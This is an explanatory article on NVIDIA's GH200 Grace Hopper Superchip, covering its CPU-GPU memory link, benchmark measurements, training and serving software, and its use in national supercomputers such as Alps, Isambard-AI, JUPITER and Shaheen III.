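# NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip in National Supercomputers

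## How the GH200 works, from its announcement to its first measurements

The GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip is a computing module that the American chip company NVIDIA put into production in 2023. "Superchip" is NVIDIA's word for a module that joins processors that are separate in most servers. In the GH200, these are Grace, a general-purpose processor (CPU) with cores designed by the British firm Arm, and Hopper, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence. The module's distinguishing feature is the link between the two, which lets each use the other's memory. NVIDIA also sold Hopper without Grace, as the H100. The GH200 is the main component of several publicly funded supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, Isambard-AI in Britain and Venado in the United States.

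### Nodes, copies and benchmarks

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, called nodes, and a fast network that lets them work on one problem together. In a typical node, the CPU runs the operating system, reads the input files and starts each piece of work, and one or more GPUs do the heavy arithmetic. Each kind of processor has its own memory, and the CPU's is larger but much slower than the GPU's. Most data starts out on the CPU's side and has to cross to the GPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside servers.

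That crossing is the slow part. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the GH200 (2023), a conventional H100 gets about 3,000 gigabytes a second (GB/s) from its own memory and 128 GB/s over fifth-generation PCIe. The PCIe figure counts both directions, so data moving one way gets 64 GB/s, nearly fifty times less than the GPU's memory can supply. Programmers of GPU machines therefore put a lot of effort into copying as little data as possible, or into copying it while other work is running.

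The usual supercomputer benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), hardly tests for this problem. It times a machine as it solves a very large system of linear equations. Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks machines by their HPL speed, and the Green500 ranks them by that speed per watt. HPL uses FP64, or arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of weather or materials often need this precision. AI can mostly use shorter numbers, down to the 8 bits of FP8, which a GPU can process much faster.

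NVIDIA's datasheet for the GH200 lists a peak of 67 teraflops (trillion operations a second) for FP64 matrix arithmetic and 1,979 for FP8. The FP8 figure doubles to 3,958 with sparsity, a feature that skips half the values in a specially pruned matrix. That is almost sixty times the FP64 peak, and claims about "AI exaflops" normally use the higher figure.

### The parts, the dates and the two versions

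Grace has 72 Arm Neoverse V2 cores and up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory. NVIDIA usually quotes the memory's bandwidth as up to 500 GB/s. The March 2025 datasheet lists 384 GB/s for the 480 GB option and 512 GB/s for the 120 GB and 240 GB options. But Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, measured 486 GB/s on a 480 GB system, so the 500 GB/s figure seems fair for at least some of the chips NVIDIA shipped.

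The GH200's Hopper GPU has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic. Each can keep 2,048 threads active, for a total of about 270,000. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the GPU.

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) connects the Grace CPU to the Hopper GPU. Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, describe it as ten links, each with nine data signals that carry 40 gigabits a second apiece. Each link therefore carries 360 gigabits, or 45 gigabytes, a second, and the ten together carry 450 GB/s in each direction. NVIDIA's advertised 900 GB/s is the sum of the two directions. The link uses little of the module's power, which operators can set anywhere from 450 to 1,000 watts. At the 1.3 picojoules per bit given in NVIDIA's white paper, full traffic in both directions would draw a little over 9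 watts.

Suppose a program has 90 GB of data in Grace's memory, nearly enough to fill the GPU's memory on the first version of the chip. The time to read or move it depends on the path:

| Path | Rated speed, one way | Time for 90 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper from its own HBM3 | 4,000 GB/s | 0.02 s |
| Grace from its own LPDDR5X | up to 500 GB/s | 0.18 s |
| Grace's memory to Hopper over NVLink-C2C | 450 GB/s | 0.2 s |
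| CPU memory to a GPU over PCIe 5 | 64 GB/s | 1.4 s |

The two middle rows are nearly equal, and I would not read that as an accident of rounding.

The link between Grace and Hopper is about as fast as Grace's memory, so Hopper can in principle read that memory almost as quickly as Grace can. A faster link would have helped little unless Grace's memory were also faster.

NVIDIA (2021) announced Grace, its first CPU for data centres, on 12 April 2021 and named the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and Los Alamos National Laboratory as the first to build supercomputers with it. On 22 March 2022, NVIDIA (2022) introduced NVLink-C2C as a new interconnect and described the combined module, the Grace Hopper Superchip, as "announced last year". NVIDIA (2023) declared the GH200 in full production on 28 May 2023 and said systems would follow later that year.

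On 8 August, NVIDIA (2023) unveiled a second version with newer memory, HBM3e, and expected manufacturers to deliver systems in the second quarter of 2024. The first version has 96 GB of HBM3 at 4 terabytes a second (TB/s), and the second has 144 GB of HBM3e at 4.9 TB/s. NVIDIA advertised up to 3.5 times the memory and three times the bandwidth, but those figures were for a server with two superchips. Each new superchip has 50% more memory and just over 20% more bandwidth than the first version.

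Some sources give the newer version's memory as 141 GB and others as 144 GB, and both are right. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals GH200 Grace Hopper GPU With 141GB of HBM3e*, NVIDIA fits six 24 GB stacks, or 144 GB, but makes only 141 GB accessible so that more of the chips it produces are good enough to sell. The August release used the lower figure (282 GB for a pair), while the white paper and the datasheet use the higher one.

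### One page table for two processors

The GH200's fast link makes copying data quicker. The chip also removes the need for many copies by changing how the GPU finds data.

Programs use virtual memory addresses rather than physical ones. The operating system keeps a page table that maps each range of virtual addresses to a block, or page, of physical memory. A processor looks up translations in this table and keeps recent ones in a small, fast store called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

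In a PCIe server, the CPU and the GPU have separate page tables. When a program allocates memory with the standard C function malloc, the entry goes into the CPU's table only, and a GPU thread that tries to use the same address fails. Programmers have had two main ways around this. They can allocate a second block on the GPU, copy the data there, run the calculation and copy the results back. Or they can use what NVIDIA calls managed memory, in which both processors use the same address and the software moves pages automatically. When the GPU tries to access a page that isn't in its memory, a page fault interrupts it and NVIDIA's driver migrates the whole page across.

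On the GH200, both processors share one page table, which sits in Grace's memory. As Schieffer and colleagues describe it, a read by the GPU goes like this:

1. A GPU thread reads a virtual address, and the GPU's caches do not hold the data.
2. The GPU looks for the translation in its TLB. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 4.
3. If not, it sends a request over NVLink-C2C to Grace's memory management unit, which searches the shared page table and sends back the physical address. The GPU stores the answer in its TLB.
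4. The GPU fetches the data from that physical address, crossing the link if the address lies in Grace's memory. It takes as little as one cache line, 128 bytes.
5. The line goes into the GPU's cache, and the thread carries on.

Grace can read Hopper's memory through the same table, in pieces as small as 64 bytes. After step 5, there are two copies of the same data, and Grace might change the original. The hardware keeps the copies consistent using an Arm protocol, so the programmer doesn't have to. This is called cache coherence. The link also supports atomic operations, in which one processor reads and changes a value in a single step that the other cannot interrupt, so threads on both can safely update a shared counter or table.

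Avoiding page migration reduces data movement most when a program needs small, scattered pieces of data. Grace's pages are 4 or 64 kilobytes. If the GPU needs one 128-byte line from a 64-kilobyte page, migration moves 512 times as much data as needed, and the page may have to move back when the CPU next needs it.

The GH200 can still migrate data, which helps when the GPU uses the same data repeatedly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each region of Grace's memory. When a count passes a threshold (256 by default), the GPU notifies the driver, which can then move those pages into HBM. New pages go into the memory of whichever processor uses them first, a rule called first touch. Khalilov and colleagues tried to find the break-even point for migration with a small program in which Hopper and Grace took turns writing to the same data. Managed memory performed better only once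 Hopper made about 128 passes in a row before Grace's turn.

Hopper keeps a second page table for memory that a program reserves with cudaMalloc, the traditional NVIDIA call, and Grace cannot directly read that memory. An older GPU program will therefore run on a GH200 but keep copying data between CPU and GPU memory until someone changes how it requests memory. IBM's Power9 servers had already used a similar address translation service with an earlier generation of NVIDIA GPUs.

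### The measurements on Alps

In its white paper, NVIDIA projected large gains from this design, including 4.5 times the throughput of a PCIe system for a language model too big for the GPU's memory, but the paper's performance charts were simulations. Khalilov and colleagues, a group from ETH Zurich and CSCS with one co-author at NVIDIA, had real hardware, an early-access part of the Swiss national supercomputer Alps, whose nodes hold four GH200s each.

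The researchers wrote small programs that only read, write or copy memory, and chose which memory held the data. They started all threads at the same clock reading and measured the time until the last one finished. They discarded a warm-up, averaged the next ten runs, and compared each result with the theoretical limit of the path the data took.

Hopper read Grace's memory at 93% of the link's limit, or about 420 GB/s, and wrote to it at 84%. Grace was much slower with Hopper's memory, reading at 53% of the limit, or about 240 GB/s, and writing at 64%. This is probably partly because Grace's 72 cores cannot keep as many memory requests in flight as Hopper's hundreds of thousands of threads. Schieffer and colleagues ran a standard copying test on another GH200 and also found that data moved faster towards the GPU, at 375 GB/s, than back, at 297 GB/s. Data that both processors need is therefore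 often better kept in Grace's memory.

Performance also dropped when both processors were busy, so simple tests of one processor at a time show the best case. With Hopper constantly reading across the link, Grace's writes to Hopper's memory fell to 17% of the theoretical rate.

Khalilov and colleagues also tested matrix multiplication, the operation at the core of both HPL and neural networks, using NVIDIA's library and matrices of 4 GB each. In FP16 (16-bit numbers), they measured 612 teraflops with both input matrices in HBM. With one of the two in Grace's memory, the speed dropped by roughly nine-tenths, to about 58 teraflops. In FP64, it fell from 58 teraflops to 13 or 6.5, depending on which matrix was in Grace's memory.

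The link could not feed the GPU fast enough, but its speed alone does not explain the slowdown. A 4 GB matrix in FP16 has about 44,700 rows and columns, and multiplying two of them takes about 180 trillion operations, or 0.3 seconds at 612 teraflops. Sending 4 GB over the link takes about 0.01 seconds, so a single transfer would add little to the run time. At 58 teraflops the multiplication takes about 3 seconds, long enough for the link to carry the whole matrix about three hundred times.

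Repeated fetching probably explains the drop. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *C2CServe*, point out that ordinary matrix routines assume that their inputs sit in HBM, where fetching a block again takes little time. In a smaller multiplication that they ran, such a routine moved 5.37 GB across the link to use a 0.13 GB matrix. They rewrote the routine to keep each block of that matrix on the GPU until it was no longer needed. Traffic over the link fell to 0.13 GB and the time fell from 16.4 to 4.0 milliseconds, though traffic in HBM increased. So existing software does suffer the drop that Khalilov and colleagues measured, but part of it comes from how that software fetches data.

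### Putting Grace's memory to use

Luo and colleagues built their routine for a service that offers many language models, most of which get few requests. The models can't all fit in HBM, and loading one on demand makes the user wait. C2CServe keeps the models in Grace's memory, and the GPU reads them from there as it works. On a GH200, it cut the delay in starting an idle model by up to 7.1 times compared with existing on-demand serving systems, and by up to 4.6 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

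It also ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on one superchip, where two rival systems ran out of memory. That model's weights take up 140 GB, more than the 96 GB of HBM. Reading all the weights over the link takes at least 0.3 seconds, so a single user would get about three tokens (word fragments) a second at best. That is slow for a chat, but when several users are served together, each read of the weights can produce a token for every one of them.

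Training needs far more memory than serving. With the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should adjust it) and twelve for the optimizer, the part of the program that makes the adjustment. Offloading systems move the optimizer's data and its fairly light arithmetic to the CPU. The best-known of them, ZeRO-Offload, dates from the days of slow PCIe links. In *SuperOffload*, Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found that such systems left Hopper idle for 40 to 50% of each training step.

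SuperOffload changes several design choices that made sense on PCIe. ZeRO-Offload sends gradients as 16-bit numbers to reduce traffic on the link, and the CPU then converts them to 32 bits. SuperOffload converts them on the GPU and sends twice the data, because on a GH200 this takes about half the time. It groups data into 64-megabyte batches, since the link reaches full speed only with large transfers and can drop to 50 GB/s with small ones. Older systems wait to run the optimizer until all the gradients have arrived and passed a check for errors. SuperOffload gets its biggest gain by starting the optimizer at once, checking afterwards and undoing the step if something was wrong, which happened in 0.12% of steps once a long test run had stabilized.

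On one GH200 with 480 GB of Grace memory, SuperOffload trained models twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average, and 2.5 times as fast in the best case. It could train models with up to 25 billion parameters, compared with 15 billion for ZeRO-Offload and 3.5 billion for standard PyTorch without offloading. It was also up to 67% faster than PyTorch on models small enough to train without offloading, because offloading freed HBM to process more data at a time.

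Those model sizes depend on how much memory the buyer chose for Grace. At 16 bytes each, 25 billion parameters need 400 GB, which fits in the test system's 576 GB. Each superchip in Alps has 128 GB on Grace and 96 GB on Hopper, so it can hold at most 14 billion parameters at that size, before counting working space.

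## 2023 and 2024: how the chip was packaged and who bought it first

Training a larger model takes several superchips, which have to exchange data at every step, and the speed of that exchange depends on how the manufacturer wired them together. NVIDIA offered the GH200 singly and in groups of two, four, 32 and 256. Most of the large public machines use the group of four, called the quad GH200 node. NVIDIA designed the two largest groups mainly for AI and cloud companies, and the best-known buyer of the 32-chip version switched to newer chips within four months.

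### Groups of two, four, 32 and 256

Each Hopper GPU has 18 connections for NVLink, which NVIDIA uses to link GPUs to each other. NVLink-C2C, the link inside the superchip, is separate. Each of the 18 connections carries 25 GB/s in each direction, so a GPU can send 450 GB/s in total. The groups differ in where these connections go.

In the two-chip server, known as the dual GH200 or NVL2, each GPU can use its full 450 GB/s to reach the other. With HBM3e, the pair has 288 GB of GPU memory, enough to serve the 70-billion-parameter Llama without reading its weights from Grace's memory.

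The quad node has no switch either. Each GPU has six direct links to each of the other three, which give 150 GB/s per neighbour. On Alps, Khalilov and colleagues measured 132 GB/s. The four Grace processors have their own coherent links to one another, and the operating system treats the node as one computer with 288 CPU cores and four GPUs.

The NVL32 connects 32 superchips in one rack through switches, so any two GPUs can exchange data at 450 GB/s. NVIDIA intended it for very large language models and for recommender systems, which look up users and products in tables that can run to terabytes. Each GPU can address 19.5 terabytes of memory across the rack, but only 4.5 terabytes are HBM. The rest is slower memory attached to the Grace CPUs.

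The DGX GH200, which NVIDIA announced in May 2023, added a second layer of switches to join 256 superchips. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA: Grace Hopper Has Entered Full Production*, it filled 24 racks. NVIDIA (2023) recommended its eight-GPU H100 server for the many AI and scientific programs that fit in that server's memory, and claimed speedups of four to seven times from the DGX GH200 only for work that needs terabytes of memory.

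| Configuration | Superchips joined by NVLink | Speed between two GPUs, one way | Maximum memory, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL2 | 2 | 450 GB/s | 1.2 TB |
| Quad GH200 | 4 | 150 GB/s | 2.3 TB |
| NVL32 | 32 | 450 GB/s | 19.5 TB |
| DGX GH200 | 256 | 450 GB/s | 144 TB |

The nominal speed between any two GPUs in the quad node is a third of that in an NVL32, so sending 90 GB from one to another takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2. But a GPU that sends 30 GB to each of its three neighbours at once uses all 18 connections and finishes in 0.2 seconds, the same as with a switch. Programs that split their work evenly over the four GPUs often exchange data this way, so they lose much less speed than the table suggests.

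Sending data to a fifth GPU takes longer because it sits in another node. On Alps, each superchip connects to the rest of the machine through a 200-gigabit port, which carries 25 GB/s each way. Sending the same 90 GB through that port takes 3.6 seconds, eighteen times as long as in an NVL32. A 530-billion-parameter model needs 1,060 GB for its weights in 16-bit numbers. It fits in the GPU memory of a single NVL32 rack but would need at least three of Alps's quad nodes. In a preliminary projection, NVIDIA estimated that an NVL32 would run a model of this size twice as fast as 32 H100s in eight-GPU servers.

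The design also has a smaller drawback inside the node. Khalilov and colleagues copied data to a GPU at 416 GB/s from its own Grace's memory, but at only 88 GB/s from a neighbouring Grace's memory. A program that treats the node's memory as a single pool can therefore run slowly for no obvious reason.

### What became of the large systems

In November 2023, AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud business, announced that it would be the first cloud provider to offer the NVL32. It also said it would host Project Ceiba, a supercomputer for NVIDIA's own researchers with 16,384 GH200s, or 512 racks of 32.

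NVIDIA announced its Blackwell generation of GPUs in March 2024, and AWS (2024) said the same day that Ceiba would have 20,736 Blackwell GPUs instead of GH200s. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that the GH200 design "has been scrapped". AWS's *Project Ceiba*, a page updated since late 2025, lists two kinds of Blackwell system and no GH200s. The largest GH200 machine announced for a cloud was therefore never built in that form. It is unclear whether AWS ever rented out NVL32 racks to other customers.

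AWS advertised the new Ceiba as six times as powerful, at 414 AI exaflops instead of 65, but the new figure is for 4-bit operations and the old one is for 8-bit operations. The Next Platform put the gain at 3.1 times when both versions are measured at 8 bits, with about a fifth more GPUs in the new one.

NVIDIA expected the DGX GH200 to be available by the end of 2023, with Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft among the first users. It also planned to join four DGX GH200s into a machine for its own use, Helios, with 1,024 superchips. It is unclear whether NVIDIA delivered any of these systems. In March 2024 Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's data-centre computing business, told The Next Platform that the 256-GPU limit of that generation of switches was theoretical and meant for research, not production. The name may also have been reused for the smaller system. BSI's *NVIDIA DGX H200*, a reseller's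 page, describes a DGX GH200 with 32 superchips and 19.5 TB.

Cost is a likely reason. Copper cables can carry NVLink's signals only about the length of a rack. Longer links need optical transceivers, which are expensive and use a lot of power. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, blame the price of transceivers for NVIDIA's failure to ship a 256-GPU H100 system, and a GH200 system spread over 24 racks would have had the same problem.

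Patel and colleagues also attribute the GH200's low overall sales to its ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Most customers who evaluated it told NVIDIA that one CPU per GPU was too expensive for their work. The usual H100 server has two CPUs for eight GPUs. NVIDIA seems to have responded to this complaint with the Blackwell superchip, which has one Grace CPU for two GPUs. The standard Blackwell rack keeps the NVL32's basic design, with 72 GPUs connected through switches over copper.

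### Why national centres took the quad node

NVIDIA presented the quad GH200 in November 2023, in *New Class of Accelerated, Efficient AI Systems*, along with a list of public supercomputers that would use it. It later became known as the GH200 NVL4, according to Computing's *Nvidia unveils four-GPU Superchip*.

Some buyers committed too early to choose the NVL32. The University of Bristol signed its contract for Isambard-AI in mid-October 2023, over a month before AWS and NVIDIA announced their plans for the rack. The Swiss and American centres had committed to Grace in 2021.

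Centres of this kind also buy complete machines from a supercomputer manufacturer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French company Eviden both designed the quad node into their existing liquid-cooled cabinets, which pack superchips very densely. HPE planned to fit 5,280 of Isambard-AI's superchips in 12 cabinets, or 440 in each, whereas the same 5,280 would fill 165 NVL32 racks. Each HPE cabinet holds nearly 14 times as many superchips as an NVL32 rack and, though much bigger than an ordinary rack, is far less than 14 times the size.

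A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and spreads them over hundreds of nodes. Each block mainly exchanges data at its edges with the blocks next to it, so a fast group of 32 GPUs helps less than it does in training a huge language model. The powerful CPU that cloud companies didn't want to pay for is useful in science, where many programs still have large parts that nobody has rewritten for GPUs.

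Some centres did not use NVLink between superchips. Vista at the University of Texas and the Japanese machine shared by the universities of Tsukuba and Tokyo have one GH200 per node. Dan Stanzione, the director of the Texas centre, called Vista a "stepping stone" that would get its users accustomed to an Arm CPU and a closely coupled GPU before a much larger system arrived. *NVIDIA Grace Hopper Superchip Powers 40+ AI Supercomputers Across Global Research Centers* (Lee, 2023) reported that, by NVIDIA's count, the scientific machines that centres had planned or ordered by November 2023 totalled about 200 AI exaflops.

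### Venado and Alps

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and does a lot of open research, and the Swiss centre CSCS both expected to have their Grace machines running in 2023 but got them in 2024.

HPE built Venado for Los Alamos to use in research on materials science, energy and AI. The laboratory unveiled it in April 2024, and NVIDIA described it as the first GH200 system deployed in the United States. Venado has 2,560 GH200s and 920 Grace CPU Superchips, modules that join two Graces and have no GPU. The Grace CPU Superchips are for programs that cannot use a GPU. On a GH200, those programs would leave the GPU, the most expensive part of the module, idle. Because both modules have the same Arm cores, programmers can compile the CPU part of their code once and run it on either.

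Alps is about four times as large. CSCS in Lugano inaugurated it in September 2024 with 2,688 quad nodes, or 10,752 GH200s. The nodes communicate over Slingshot, HPE's version of Ethernet for supercomputers. Slingshot's switches form groups with direct links between them, so a message needs only a few hops to cross the machine. Each superchip has its own port, so the four in a node don't share one connection.

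On HPL, Alps reached 434.9 petaflops (434,900 teraflops), or about 40 teraflops per superchip. Khalilov and colleagues got 58 teraflops from a single GPU. The difference presumably comes from power limits and from exchanging data between nodes.

CSCS uses software to divide the nodes of Alps into separate clusters, each with a system suited to its users. Daint is for general simulation, Clariden for machine learning, and Santis, where Khalilov and colleagues made their measurements, for weather and climate. A climate group can keep the same compilers for years while the AI researchers update theirs every few weeks, and CSCS can move nodes from one cluster to another when demand changes. However, its staff have to maintain several systems.

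### Isambard-AI, from 3,000 GPUs to 5,448

Isambard-AI began much later than Alps but moved much faster. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) trace the project to *The Future of Compute*, a government-commissioned report published in spring 2023. The report found that Britain lacked supercomputers suited to AI and recommended a national AI Research Resource. The government set aside £900 million for computing, and at the start of July officials asked supercomputing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months.

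Bristol was one of the few places with several spare megawatts and a site where it could use them, as much by luck as by planning. It was already preparing a smaller, CPU-only machine, Isambard 3, in a modular data centre, which is delivered by lorry in finished sections. The site was a car park at a research centre on the edge of the city. Planning permission there took eight weeks, while the university expected it to take six months or more in the city centre.

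In mid-July the university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs. The responsible ministry first called on 18 August, and after some weeks of discussion it asked for the largest system that the site's 5 megawatts could power. The government announced the award on 13 September. HPE won the contract in mid-October and worked out with NVIDIA that 5,448 GH200s would fit within that limit, 82% more than the university had proposed.

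The five-megawatt limit allows about 920 watts for each of the 5,448 superchips, including its share of the network, storage and cooling. A GH200 alone can draw up to 1,000 watts, so Bristol cannot run them all at maximum power at once. The electricity supply, rather than the budget or the number of chips available, determined the size of this national machine.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware cost at over £200 million, including the data centre and its power and cooling equipment. That works out at roughly £37,000 per superchip. With electricity and staff for five or six years, the total comes to over £300 million.

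The team put the first 168 superchips, phase 1, into the data centre it had designed for Isambard 3 so that researchers could have early access. The data centre's sections arrived on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled them in 24 hours and began installing computers the next day. On 26 March the team powered up the 168 superchips and successfully repeated the factory tests, including HPL, on all of them. It planned to admit the first users in May or June. Phase 1 had taken a little over five months from the signing of the contract.

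### Which memory the machines have

Some press reports mistakenly say that these machines have the newer HBM3e memory. The similar product names make this mistake easy to make. *Computing*, for instance, describes the GPU in a GH200 as an H200, which is a separate Hopper product that always has HBM3e.

Khalilov and colleagues report that each GPU in Alps has 96 GB of HBM3. Papers on JUPITER give the same amount for that machine, which is consistent with the 864 GB per quad node that NVIDIA announced. That is 216 GB per superchip, with 96 GB on Hopper and 120 GB on Grace. If Hopper had 144 GB, only 72 GB would remain for Grace, and NVIDIA doesn't list such a version.

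The evidence on the other two is less direct. Phase 1 of Isambard-AI was running in March 2024, before NVIDIA expected manufacturers to deliver the first HBM3e systems, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe its superchips as identical to those planned for the rest of the machine. Venado was also ready too early for HBM3e to be plausible. All four machines therefore almost certainly have the first version of the chip, and waiting for the second would have delayed them by several months.

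### Shaheen III and the American export rules

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, tightened its rules on AI chips and extended them to dozens of countries beyond China. Under the new rules, Saudi Arabia needed individual American licences to import GH200s, but Britain, Germany and Switzerland did not.

Under the rules, a chip's "total processing performance" is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. The GH200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Using 16-bit operations gives practically the same score, because the chip performs half as many of them a second. The Grace CPU and the fast link to it make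 no real difference to the score, so the GH200 falls under the rules because of its Hopper GPU, just as the H100 does.

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) had planned its Shaheen III supercomputer in two parts. The CPU part was running in 2023. The other part was to have 2,800 GH200s in 700 quad nodes, with 96 GB of HBM3 per GPU, according to KAUST's *ShaheenIII Introduction* (2025). HPE was already building it when the new rules took effect in November 2023. American officials then slowed export licences for the whole Middle East while they reviewed the national security risks. According to 3DTested's *U.S. Delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*, which cites Bloomberg, officials worried that buyers would resell the chips to China, that Chinese companies would use them remotely, or that the chips would end up in military projects.

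The Bureau eventually granted the licence. In *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025), KAUST announced that it had accepted the GPU part and taken ownership of it from HPE in October 2025, under conditions set by the Bureau. KAUST did not give the date of the licence or explain the two-year delay, so the review may not account for all of it.

The GPU part reached 122.8 petaflops on HPL, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer*, and ranked 18th on the TOP500 list of November 2025. That is about 44 teraflops per superchip, slightly more than on Alps. KAUST planned to open the system to researchers in early 2026, more than a year after CSCS inaugurated Alps, which uses the same chip.

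## 2025 and 2026: the largest machines and what they have been used for

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, has more than twice as many GH200s as Alps and was the first European machine to reach one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on HPL. Climate researchers have used both machines to run a model of the whole Earth that uses Grace and Hopper at the same time. A Swiss team has also trained a large open language model on Alps, a job that probably gained little from the link between the two processors. GH200 machines also hold the top places for energy efficiency, but a machine's size and how its operators tune it affect that ranking at least as much as the chip does.

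### JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Hangang

EuroHPC, the supercomputing joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, bought JUPITER, which officially opened on 5 September 2025. It has 5,884 quad nodes, or 23,536 GH200s, in Eviden's liquid-cooled cabinets. The nodes communicate over InfiniBand, NVIDIA's supercomputer network. Each superchip has its own 200-gigabit port, as on Alps.

In June 2025, before the installation was complete, JUPITER reached 793.4 petaflops on HPL. In November it reached 1,000 petaflops, according to *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025). Its November entry lists 4,801,344 cores. TOP500 counts 204 cores per superchip (Grace's 72 cores plus Hopper's 132 multiprocessors), so the run used 23,536 superchips, which averaged 42.5 teraflops each.

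JUPITER's full design is slightly larger. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 24,576 superchips, while *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues, 2026) gives a round figure of 24,000 in 125 racks. It is unclear whether Jülich has installed the rest. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that JUPITER was fifth on the TOP500 in November 2026. The order of the top ten had not changed since June.

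The University of Bristol completed Isambard-AI in July 2025, with 1,362 quad nodes and the planned 5,448 GH200s. Its HPL result of about 216 petaflops comes from 1,260 of those nodes. They averaged 171.8 teraflops each, or 43 teraflops per superchip, almost the same as on JUPITER. At that rate the whole machine would have reached about 234 petaflops, so its TOP500 ranking slightly understates its size.

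National centres were still installing GH200s in 2026, three years after the chip went into production. According to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026), the fastest newcomer on the November 2026 list was Hangang, a GH200 machine at the Korean science-information institute KISTI. Hangang uses the same HPE hardware as Alps and reached 342.6 petaflops, which suggests roughly 8,000 superchips. Europe's next exascale machine, Alice Recoque, will have AMD processors instead. It is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

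### Training Apertus on Alps

Apertus is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 of Alps's GPUs, or 38% of the machine (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

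Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, or 6.3 trillion trillion operations for the larger model. If every GPU ran without pause at the 612 teraflops that Khalilov and colleagues measured for 16-bit matrix multiplication, training would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 4,096 GPUs. No real run is that efficient, so a 16-bit run of this size would occupy over a third of a national supercomputer for more than a month.

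At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training data structures take up 1,120 GB, so a single copy needs at least 12 GPUs, or three quad nodes, before any working space. A training run on thousands of GPUs keeps many copies, gives each of them different text and then combines their gradients, so one faulty node can stop the whole job. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list several engineering problems, including faults in the system software, unstable software containers, and difficulties with saving and restarting the run.

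The team also changed the model's design and optimizer, which made training 30 to 40% more efficient in tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. For a public centre with a fixed number of GPUs, this is like having about a third more hardware.

Most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training data. The Apertus team released its training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts that rebuild the data set. It used only publicly available text and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already collected their pages. The data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. To prevent the models from memorizing text, the team used a version of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal. The models did not reproduce passages word for word even after training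 on them 128 times.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus 70B the first fully open model trained at this scale, and in 2025 it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Alps helped the project mainly by giving a university team thousands of GPUs. The team used an extended version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's standard training package, which also runs on ordinary H100 servers. They could probably have trained Apertus just as well on the same number of H100s.

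### The whole Earth at 1.25 kilometres

The climate simulation did depend on Grace. A climate model with cells 1.25 km across can calculate storm clouds directly, whereas coarser models have to estimate their average effect. But covering the globe at this resolution takes 336 million columns of air with 90 layers each, and the model has to advance the atmosphere in 10-second steps.

Klocke and colleagues ran ICON, a German-Swiss weather and climate model, at this resolution. Earlier global simulations this fine had covered the atmosphere and sometimes the ocean. Theirs also included vegetation, sea ice, ocean biology and the carbon that moves between them, for a total of nearly 800 billion values at each time step.

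The atmosphere and the land ran on the Hopper GPUs, and the ocean, its sea ice and its biology ran on the Grace CPUs. GPUs are poorly suited to the ocean model because it handles fast surface waves by solving one set of equations for the entire ocean, which requires all the processors to exchange results repeatedly with very little arithmetic in between. The ocean also changes slowly enough for the model to use 60-second time steps, and it exchanges heat, water and carbon with the atmosphere only once every ten simulated minutes. The two halves of the model can therefore run side by side most of the time.

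Land was harder to separate because it exchanges data with the air at every step. Its vegetation model consists of many tiny GPU tasks, each of which took longer to start than to run. The researchers recorded the whole sequence once and had the GPU replay it, which made the land part eight to ten times faster.

Klocke and colleagues say they got the ocean simulation "essentially for free", since the Grace CPUs would otherwise have been mostly idle. But it does use power that the Hopper GPUs could otherwise use. Alps limits each superchip to 660 watts and JUPITER to 680, although a GH200 can draw up to 1,000. Power goes to Grace first and Hopper gets what remains, so giving the ocean too many CPU cores slows the atmosphere down. The team used 244 of the 288 cores in each node, which kept the ocean slightly ahead so that the GPUs never had to wait for it. A power limit also slows the atmosphere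 less than it slows most programs, because memory speed limits the atmosphere more than arithmetic speed does.

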